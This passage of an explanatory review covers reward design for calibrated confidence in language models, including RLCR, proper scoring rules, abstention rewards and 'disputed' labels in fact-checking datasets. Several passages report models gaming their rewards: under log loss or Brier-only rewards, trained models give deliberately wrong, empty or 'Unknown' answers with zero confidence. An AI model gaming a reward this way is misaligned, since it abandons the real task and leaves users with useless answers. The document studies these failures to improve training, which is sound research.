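which is the ordinary reward minus the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. At 50% confidence the two figures are 0.75 and −0.25.

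If the answer has a chance p of matching the key, the average reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model does best by stating the answer's actual chance of being right, p, and it then earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model states the chances accurately, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

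If the Brier score is the only reward, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right loses p(1 − p) on average. A model can therefore avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way after RLVR, it collapsed into giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but never right.

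With some proper scoring rules, adding a reward for correctness gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Log loss penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the model states confidence q and the correctness reward is added, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A calibrated answer at 50% confidence then averages 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while an answer the model knows to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns ln 1 = 0. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight on the Brier term creates the same problem below 50%.

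Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five draws. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer nearly every time. On real questions, their log-loss model was 59.5% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and showed no sign of this problem.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find models giving up on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on questions with source paragraphs, two of which they had removed at random. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

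| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Some replies were "Unknown" with confidence 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero.

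A reward that passes the theoretical test can still train badly, because a proof about the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Tan and colleagues also built a hybrid of the Brier and log scores that provably gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. On the easy mathematics problems, the model trained with this hybrid scored 33%, against 53% for the model trained with the correctness-only reward.

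### What RLCR changed in practice

The main RLCR experiment used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 modified questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the needed ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so low confidence was often justified. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of possible errors in the answer, and its confidence. The verifier counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference text.

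Damani and colleagues also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they thought might help on badly miscalibrated examples. (The example of the 70% and 80% replies in the previous section shows one way that the division can go wrong.)

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error, six unfamiliar datasets |
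|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the unfamiliar datasets, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, it halved the calibration error, but the remaining error was still large.

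The RLVR row shows overconfidence at its most extreme. The model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, with a calibration error of 0.37, and on 46% of questions in the unfamiliar datasets, with a calibration error of 0.46. A model that always claimed to be certain would get exactly these numbers, and Damani and colleagues' plots show nearly all of the model's stated confidences between 90% and 100%. RLVR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA because the model got more questions right, without making it any better at recognizing when it might be wrong.

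The RLCR model also did better on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.69, while the RLVR model scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

RLVR harms calibration mainly outside the training domain, where the harm ranges from none to severe across experiments. In further runs by Damani and colleagues, calibration error on unfamiliar questions rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for the newer Qwen3-8B and stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its error on other subjects rose from 0.34 to 0.48.

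Most of RLCR's advantage came from its training. The RLVR model had never practised stating a confidence, which could have made the test unfair to it, so Damani and colleagues gave it RLCR's instructions to analyse its own uncertainty. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Models trained with RLCR can still give inconsistent confidences. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. For example, a model might state 70% confidence in "yes" in one reply and 60% confidence in "no" in the next.

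### Why confidence bunches

Later tests of RLCR have given less favourable results. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR and four related methods to Qwen3-8B. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's replies stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of its replies were wrong. RLCR lowered the average calibration error, but the model's stated confidence still moved between a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

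Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually tries. If a model says "95%" in 98% of its replies, all eight replies in a group will say "95%" about 85% of the time. Such a group provides no evidence that "60%" would have earned more. They prove more generally that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model states it.

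Their fix is to first train the model with CalibSFT, a round of supervised training that gets it used to the whole range of confidence levels. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, each right one gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then balance the training set so that low targets are as common as high ones. With CalibSFT beforehand, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

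*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports an odder case of bunching: a model trained with RLCR on one mathematics dataset used only the confidences 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A 4-billion-parameter model did not have this problem. In another run from the same paper, accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the theorem, because giving a worse answer never increases the expected reward under RLCR.

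*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When an overconfident model's confident replies tend to be right, an update that makes right replies more probable also makes confident replies more probable, which conflicts with the lower confidence that calibration requires. The theorem describes the policy training should reach if it could find the best one, whereas this conflict arises in the updates along the way. The paper proposes training reasoning and confidence separately.

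Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks for a second number. The model states its confidence in its reasoning (r) as well as in its answer (q), and the reward becomes

$$R = z - (q-z)^2 - \begin{cases}\lambda_1 (q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer picks. The extra term is meant to stop a model from being sure of an answer that it reached by reasoning it doubts. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics with each reward. RL-ARC recovered part of the accuracy that RLCR lost, and in most cases it was also better calibrated.

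| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
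| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

Part of the gain in calibration may come from the extra term pushing stated confidence down. Under the Brier score alone, a model earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right, but the extra term lets it earn more by understating that chance. With both weights set to 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most when the model states about 48%. Smaller weights shrink the gap, and at 0.1 the best statement is about 59%. These models were overconfident, so a downward push would have reduced their calibration error. But lower confidence can't be the only change, because on Qwen3-8B the AUROC for mathematics also rose from 0.76 to 0.83, and lowering every confidence without changing their order would have left it the same.

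### Paying for "I don't know"

A simpler scheme lets the model decline to answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if L = 1, more than 75% sure if L = 3, and more than 90% sure if L = 9. RLVR corresponds to L = 0, where any guess is at least as good as declining.

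Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmark questions should state such a threshold, which they call a confidence target. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would state the penalty for a mistake. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives the same pairs as above.

The RLCR reward is an average of the rewards from such quizzes, with each threshold t weighted in proportion to 1 − t, so that low thresholds come up more often than high ones. Tan and colleagues show that any such average over many thresholds, whatever the weighting, rewards honest confidence and best effort. Under RLCR, a model that states 60% gets the same reward as if it had answered every quiz with a threshold below 60% and declined the rest.

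In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with L = 1. To show why this matters under GRPO, they use a group of two replies, one that declines to answer and one that is wrong. A right-or-wrong reward scores both the same, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the reply that declines a positive advantage and the wrong reply a negative one.

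They compared the two rewards on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult.

| Model | Wrong answers, two-valued reward | Wrong answers, TruthRL | Right answers, two-valued reward | Right answers, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 47.7% | 18.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 12.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
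| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |

TruthRL removed most of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right ones by 6 to 10 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which L is supposed to represent. The paper's most prominent result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from comparing TruthRL with the untrained Llama on one of the four sets.

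A model that declines to answer conveys less than one that states a probability. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the same 50% threshold. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, far closer to RLVR's 0.37 than to RLCR's 0.03. The comparison is a little harsh, because they had to forbid the model from declining in order to measure its confidence, but the reward had only taught it to judge whether it was more or less than 50% likely to be right.

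The three-valued reward changes almost nothing for the employment claim. In the group from the first section, six replies assert the claim and two say the evidence is mixed. If the verifier counts the mixed replies as declining to answer and the answer key marks the claim "true", the six assertions earn 1 and the two mixed replies earn 0. These are the same rewards as under RLVR, so the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. The only change is that a mixed reply now earns a higher reward than a denial.

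A larger penalty wouldn't help either, because an assertion that always matches the key never incurs it. The penalty would matter if the developer drew the label at random from the literature, with "true" coming up 60% of the time. With L = 3, asserting would then score −0.6 on average, which is worse than declining.

Wei and colleagues also tried directly rewarding the model for declining questions beyond its knowledge. They counted a question as beyond its knowledge if none of 256 sampled answers was right. That works for obscure names and dates. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of the 256 answers will almost certainly match the reference answer, so this method would rarely pick out a disputed claim.

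### Labels from later events

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of a doubtful answer key because their answers become known with time. We can find out in July, for example, whether a bill passed by June. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on such questions. The model sees only information from before the forecast date and states a probability, which a proper scoring rule rewards according to the eventual outcome. Because the probability is itself the answer, the model can't expect a higher reward from giving a worse answer, and the reward needs no separate term for correctness.

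Outcomes are reliable labels, but they are noisy in the same way as the randomly drawn labels in the previous section. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that training on outcomes alone may also teach a model to state the base rate and ignore the details of each question, like a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning. *OpenForecaster* notes that on yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

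Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to state a team's chance of winning at a given moment in an American football game. Rewarding it according to which team won failed, because a single result is a noisy measure of a probability and because the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the single result with the share of past games won by teams in a similar position, and excluded the reasoning from the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market when it gave its forecast directly.

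The football reward is effectively a justified credence label, because its probability comes from counting real results in comparable cases. It also shows how much the method relies on having such results. A simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the trained model, so the language model did not make the forecasts more accurate. For minimum-wage rises, there is no record of a thousand earlier cases, each with a known effect on employment, from which to calculate a probability.

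A developer could turn the employment claim into forecasts, but they would be about something different. The question "Will restaurant employment in this state be lower a year after the wage rise?" has a definite answer, but employment might fall because of a recession, and the claim is about what the wage rise caused. "Will the next large review of the studies report a reduction?" is closer to the claim, but its answer depends on what the reviewers write. A model could become very good at answering both questions and still have no well-founded probability for the claim.

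Forecasting practice might teach a model a more general habit of following the evidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this along with several other interventions. It breaks truth-seeking down into seven failures to avoid, such as confirmation bias and parroting common wisdom. Training on the Brier score improved the model's forecasts on the kind of question it had practised, more than supervised training or worked examples did. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Outside forecasting, the clearest benefit was that it became less likely to shade its answers to avoid giving offence.

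Transfer was poor overall. Across the interventions in the post, training on one measure had no effect on another or made it worse about half the time. Training on other measures never improved forecast accuracy.

Another intervention bears more directly on disputed questions. It rewards the model according to the share of considerations in a human-written argument that the model mentions, whatever conclusion it reaches. The training questions came partly from a Reddit forum where people debate contested opinions. Training with this reward generalized well to other topics and measures, though it seemed to make the model better at thinking of considerations but not at weighing them. Following it with Brier training worked badly, even though the Brier reward should teach weighing. The post describes its results as preliminary.

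### Confidence in the key and confidence in the claim

The RLCR theorem would hold even if the answer key were wrong. In the proof, "correct" stands for any yes-or-no signal, so the model learns to state the chance that its answer matches the key. On most trivia questions, that is close enough to the chance that the answer is right.

If the key always lists the employment claim as "true", RLCR therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence, just as the Brier score alone does. A reply of "true, 60% confident" still earns 0.84, whereas a hedged reply earned nothing under RLVR. A calibration test, the usual measure, would not reveal a problem if it used the same key, because it would score the fully confident model as perfectly calibrated on this claim.

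A model learns any consistent bias in the answer key, as it does with credence labels, but random errors also do harm. If 20% of the labels on a topic are wrong at random, a model that knows every correct answer will match only 80% of the labels, and it will learn to state 80% confidence in answers it should be sure of. Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes may carry over into a model's confidence.

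A developer might therefore leave disputed claims out of training, teach calibration on settled questions, and hope that the habit carries over to disputed ones. This seems the most promising use of these rewards, but the evidence for it is thin. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B by Damani, Lee, Wang and their colleagues, RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was between 0.20 and 0.31, apart from one run at 0.17. All of those subjects had answer keys, unlike disputed claims. The doubt in the HotpotQA training came from missing paragraphs, whereas an economist who has read every study of the minimum wage is unsure because the studies conflict. A model that has learned to notice missing information may not have learned to recognize conflicting evidence.

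A model's confidence can also refer either to a claim or to the state of the evidence on it. A well-informed model might put the employment claim's chance of being true at 60% and the chance that the evidence on it is mixed at 95%. Both estimates are sensible, and a user would probably want both, but RLCR scores only one answer and one number. If the answer key lists the claim as "true", the reply "the evidence is mixed, 95% confident" counts as wrong and earns −0.90, compared with 0 under RLVR. The penalty grows with the model's confidence, even though the reply describes the evidence accurately.

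Tan and colleagues leave a version of this problem open. When a question can't be answered from the information given, they ask whether a model should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Their analysis assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. If a developer adds "the evidence is mixed" to that set for the employment claim, the same reply earns 0.9975 with no change to the RLCR formula.

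## A separate label for disputed claims

A "disputed" label lets the answer key list "the evidence is mixed" as the correct answer. For the employment claim, an ordinary verifier then gives that reply a reward of 1 and the flat assertion a reward of 0, and nothing else about RLVR has to change. Deciding which claims get the label is harder, because people call a claim disputed for several different reasons.

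### Five meanings of "disputed"

A claim could be called disputed because studies of it point in opposite directions, because experts who know the same studies draw different conclusions, or because the public argues about it, whatever the experts think. Its wording may also allow two readings with different answers, or there may be too little evidence to judge it. The three running examples would be labeled differently under these definitions.

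| Meaning of "disputed" | Smoking causes lung cancer | A moderate minimum-wage rise reduces employment | The minimum wage should be raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the evidence | No | Yes | Only about the effects |
| Conflict among experts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public controversy | Little today | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous wording | Hardly | Yes (how big a rise, where, over what period?) | Yes (raised to what?) |
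| Lack of evidence | No | No, there are many studies | Doesn't apply |

Sorting claims by expert disagreement, public controversy or ambiguous wording puts the employment claim and the policy claim in the same class, although better evidence could settle only the employment claim. To separate factual disputes from disputes about values, a developer therefore has to examine the evidence and check whether evidence could settle the claim at all.

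Claims that lack evidence because nobody has studied them should have a different label from claims that many people have studied with conflicting results. A model that confuses the two makes a factual mistake.

Much apparent dispute may come from ambiguous wording. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) examined sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI and found that ambiguity explained much of the disagreement among annotators. In such cases a developer can rewrite the claim instead of labelling it disputed. This would only partly help with the employment claim, because economists would still disagree about a precisely worded version.

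### Counting evidence on both sides

The disputed label comes from automated fact-checking, where researchers build datasets to test programs that check claims. FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset from the first section, contains only undisputed claims. In *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) applied FEVER's method to 1,535 real claims about climate change from the internet and found that they needed to add a disputed category.

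A program retrieved five Wikipedia sentences for each claim. An average of 2.4 annotators judged whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and the majority judgment became the sentence's label. A claim counted as disputed if at least one sentence supported it and at least one refuted it. About 10% of claims (153) were disputed.

Some of these conflicts disappear on a closer reading. One disputed claim is that carbon dioxide lagged behind temperature rises by 200 to 1,000 years. The supporting sentence is about the ends of ice ages, and the refuting one is about recent warming, so both can be true. Another claim is that droughts and floods haven't changed since people began using fossil fuels. One sentence marked as refuting it only mentions that such changes may have occurred and are hard to identify.

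The rule is also fragile because one misjudged sentence can change the label. Suppose all five sentences support a claim, and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly marked as refuting it. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 sentences it would be 64%, so a claim becomes more likely to be labelled disputed as the evidence for it grows. Diggelmann and colleagues knew that majority votes on retrieved sentences are a crude way to reach a verdict, and used the claim labels only to test an existing program. They left the disputed claims out of that test, so it doesn't show how well a model can recognise them.

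Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, did run that test. Their dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and the annotation goes in stages:

1. One annotator extracts the claim from a fact-checking article and adds missing context.
2. Another writes questions about it, answers them from web pages and gives a verdict.
3. A third, who sees only the claim, the questions and the answers, gives a separate verdict.
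4. If the verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If they still differ, the claim is discarded.

The last step makes the data cleaner, but it probably removes some of the claims for which a disputed label would be most useful.

AVERITEC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The fourth combines claims on which sources disagree with claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. "Employment rose in the year after the wage rise" could be cherry-picking if employment rose much faster everywhere else. That claim is settled, so a model trained to call it disputed would describe it poorly.

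The baseline program predicted the verdict by classifying each question-and-answer pair as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and then applying the same rule as CLIMATE-FEVER. Even with the evidence that human annotators had collected, only 10% of the claims it called conflicting really had that label. It often mistook background information for refutation. The table gives F1 scores for each verdict, where 1 is perfect.

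| System | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting or cherry-picked | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Baseline, retrieved evidence | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Rare classes tend to get low F1 scores, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, since "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" each make up about 6% of the test claims. These systems are also far weaker than current models, which might do much better but would still have to learn a class that mixes two different things.

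### Conflicts that have an answer

Evidence often conflicts because a claim leaves out a place or a date. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers turned nearly 11,000 yes-or-no search queries into claims and judged Wikipedia passages against them. Two people judged each passage, and three more joined if there was any sign of evidence. About 15% of the claims had both supporting and refuting passages because the answer depended on place or time. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK and false in the USA. Under the CLIMATE-FEVER rule, all claims with both kinds of passage would count as disputed.

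That first version of the dataset used a statistical program to resolve disagreements among annotators. The later version, AmbiFC, keeps the disagreements and trains models to predict how the labels are distributed. It has no disputed class, so a developer would have to decide how divided the votes must be before a claim counts as disputed. That label would still be based on vote shares, which have the limits described earlier.

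In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) wanted to detect when AI-written answers went beyond their sources. One of their two datasets contains 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about the news. Four hired annotators checked each claim against nine or ten articles, and one of the two researchers checked it against the full collection. One of the five possible labels was "Conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", and annotators had to look for a resolution before choosing it. For example, if an article from 2020 and one from 2021 gave different figures, the dates might resolve the conflict. Annotators could not resolve it by deciding which article seemed more credible.

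With these instructions, the label became very rare, making up 1.6% of all labels annotators gave. It did not appear in the answer key, where the final labels, mostly set by majority vote, were 74% "fully supported" and 26% "not fully supported". VeriTrail, the detection program, could also return "inconclusive", but Metropolitansky and Larson left those verdicts out of the main scoring.

The ban on judging credibility makes sense for checking whether an answer matches its sources, but not for deciding what is true. A developer labelling the employment claim has to give a large, careful study more weight than a press release.

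*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes weighing the evidence the main task. Its dataset, ContraNote, comes from Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X add context to posts and rate each other's notes. The dataset covers posts that have both a note calling them misleading and a note defending them. In one task, a model decides whether each of 33,686 such posts is supported or refuted, and in another it picks which note deserves priority. The correct answers come mainly from users' ratings of the notes.

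CoVer, the fact-checking program, uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether each note supports or refutes the post. The model also scores each note from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, whether details such as time and place match, how reliable it is, and how much factual content it has. The program averages each note's four scores, adds up the averages on each side, and takes the side with the larger total. It then makes further checks before accepting a post as supported. CoVer has no disputed verdict, and it counts both ties and insufficient evidence as refuted.

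CoVer leans strongly toward answering "refuted". It was 86.0% accurate on the supported-or-refuted task, but always answering "refuted" would have scored 81.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on refuted posts, was only 64.5%. These figures imply that it got about 99% of the refuted posts right but only about 30% of the supported ones. A rival method that considers source reputation had lower accuracy (82.8%) but higher balanced accuracy (76.1%).

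Even here, when two researchers examined a sample of the conflicts by hand, they found that a third were about whether the post needed a note at all, rather than about facts. The post might be satire, for instance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a third verdict, "partially supported", for posts with some supported parts and some unsupported or refuted ones. CoVer was 80.6% accurate with this verdict included, but a partially supported claim isn't necessarily disputed, because it may be settled that one half is true and the other false.

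### How far annotators agree

Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa (κ) and alpha (α), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Dataset | What comes closest to a disputed label | How common it is | Agreement over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Sentences on both sides | 10% of claims | α = 0.33 (on sentences) |
| AVERITEC | Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 6–8% of claims | κ = 0.62 |
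| AmbiFC, first version | Passages on both sides | 15% of claims | κ = 0.36 (on passages) |
| VeriTrail's news claims | Conflict with no clear resolution | 1.6% of labels | α = 0.49 |
| ContraNote | None, every conflict gets a verdict | – | κ = 0.82 |

The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. It is still telling that the highest agreement comes from the dataset without a disputed label, whose selection rules also removed many posts with inconclusive user ratings.

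"Disputed" is probably the least reliable of the labels, but none of these projects reported agreement on it separately, and overall agreement can be high even if annotators never agree on a rare label. AVERITEC's κ of 0.62 means that two sets of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71 of 100 claims. Only six or seven of the 100 would be expected to carry the conflicting label, so the annotators could have disagreed about all of them.

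The indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, four annotators labelled the same 50 examples. Their agreement was 0.62 for "contradiction", 0.65 for "entailment" and 0.44 for "neutral", which falls between the other two labels and is only loosely similar to "disputed". In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, agreement was 0.68 on claims where no annotator felt unsure and 0.38 on the rest. A direct test would take little work, since AVERITEC has only about 300 claims with the conflicting label. New annotators could relabel them alongside a sample of the other claims.

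### What a model learns from a third answer

A 1-or-0 reward favours always giving the label most likely to match the answer key, whether there are two labels or three. If a model assigns a probability of 45% to "disputed", 35% to "true" and 20% to "false", it maximises its expected reward, at 0.45, by always answering "disputed", even though that answer has a 55% chance of not matching the key. If the probabilities for "disputed" and "true" were swapped, it would do best by always answering "true". Adding a third label therefore lets the model overstate its confidence in "disputed" as well, and still doesn't let it express doubt about which label is right.

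Rarity creates a further problem. Suppose a tenth of the training claims carry the disputed label, and the model can pick up on a warning sign, such as sources that contradict each other. The sign appears on 60% of the disputed claims and 20% of the others. Suppose also that the model can tell true claims from false ones 80% of the time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The warning sign then appears on 24% of all claims, but only a quarter of those are disputed. For a claim with the sign, "disputed" earns 0.25 on average, and the model's best guess between "true" and "false" earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The model therefore never answers "disputed", even though it has learned something about which claims are disputed.

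The developer could make a correct "disputed" worth more.

| Reward for a correct "disputed" | When the model answers "disputed" | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | Never | 0% |
| 2.4 to 14.4 | Whenever it finds the warning sign | 24% |
| Above 14.4 | Always | 100% |

A reward of 9 would make the disputed claims count as much in total as all the others. The model would then call 24% of claims disputed when only 10% are, and three-quarters of those answers would be wrong. Changing the reward wouldn't fix this, because the model can't tell disputed claims from the others well enough.

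Under GRPO, the extra weight might have no effect, for the same reason as SHALA-LLM's entropy weight. The developer would have to apply it after GRPO's division or repeat the disputed questions more often.

A better method would be to have the model state a probability for each of the three labels and score them all with squared error. In the first example, stating 45%, 35% and 20% has an expected penalty of 0.635, compared with 1.10 for stating 100% "disputed". If the labels are sound, this gives the model a reason to report its doubt about which label applies.

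The model may also learn to label claims by topic instead of by whether they are disputed. If most of the minimum-wage claims in training are disputed, the model may apply that label to anything that mentions minimum wages, including the settled claim that the US federal minimum rose in 2009. To prevent this, the training set would have to include settled claims on the same topics.

None of the papers that introduced these datasets trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a disputed label. AVERITEC's labels are public and would fit easily into RLVR, so another group may have tried it. The results above don't show how such training would affect a model's answers on factual claims.

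### Why 0.5 doesn't mean "disputed"

It might seem simpler to store a credence label of 0.5 for disputed claims. But a label of 0.5 could stand for at least three things:

- Nobody has any evidence, so 0.5 is just a starting point.
- There is strong evidence on both sides, and it happens to balance.
- People disagree about values, and half of them are on each side.

New evidence affects these three cases differently. In a simple statistical model that starts with no evidence, one favourable result moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. If the model starts with the equivalent of 50 results on each side, the same result moves it only to 0.505. When the 0.5 describes how people are divided, there is no probability to update.

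A claim can also be disputed when its credence isn't 0.5. The employment claim might deserve a credence of 0.6, and another claim could have serious studies on both sides while the evidence as a whole puts it at 0.8. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to use the label when a claim seemed about equally likely to be supported or refuted, which is close to treating it as a credence of 0.5. The claim at 0.8 wouldn't qualify under that definition.

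A developer could store both a disputed label and a confidence score, for example "disputed, 0.6". With the disputed label alone, a verifier would probably accept "the evidence leans towards a reduction, but studies disagree", "the evidence is evenly balanced" and "economists are divided" as equally good matches. The model would then earn no extra reward for saying which way the evidence leans.

### Labels that expire

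Whether a claim is disputed depends on when it is checked. Schlichtkrull and colleagues accounted for this in AVERITEC by limiting annotators' searches to pages published before the claim, although Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. An AVERITEC verdict therefore describes the evidence at about the time of the claim. ContraNote has a similar limit, because later ratings can change whether Community Notes classes a note as "currently" rated helpful.

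If a developer stores the label without a date, training will eventually penalise models for being up to date. If 10% of disputed claims were settled each year (again an invented figure), 41% of the disputed labels would be wrong after five years, and on those claims the verifier would give 0 to the right answer and 1 to "disputed". Settled claims can also become disputed when later studies fail to repeat an accepted result.

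One remedy is to put the date in the question: "On the evidence published by June 2025, does a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduce employment?" Later studies don't make the answer out of date. The developer still has to review the labels for undated questions, since most users want to know what the evidence shows now.

VeriTrail uses dates to resolve conflicts, which works for facts that change, such as which country has the largest population, but doesn't work well for research. A study from 2026 doesn't replace one from 2020 if both estimate the same effect, and the older one may be better.

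### Manufactured doubt

For decades, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and lung cancer look unsettled. Doubt was enough, even if people weren't persuaded that smoking was safe. A disputed label gives opponents of a well-supported claim a similar target. If they get the smoking claim moved from "true" to "disputed", training will teach the model false balance by rewarding it for calling the claim disputed and penalising it for saying the claim is true.

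How easily opponents can get a claim labeled disputed depends on the definition. A loud campaign is enough if the label covers any public controversy. If the definition requires disagreement among experts, opponents need some experts on their side, and the result depends on how the developer counts them. The CLIMATE-FEVER rule requires only one refuting sentence, as long as the retrieval program finds it.

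Weighing the evidence helps, but not if many poor items can outweigh a few good ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that conflicts on social media are often deliberate, with misinformation written to look authoritative, and that methods which count how often something appears have trouble with this. CoVer's totals have a similar weakness. Three good items that support a claim, each with a quality score of 0.9, add up to 2.7. Seven poor items against it, each scoring 0.4, add up to 2.8, so the claim loses. CoVer has a minimum quality score but applies it only after picking the winning side. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that groups can coordinate to manipulate the ratings behind their labels.

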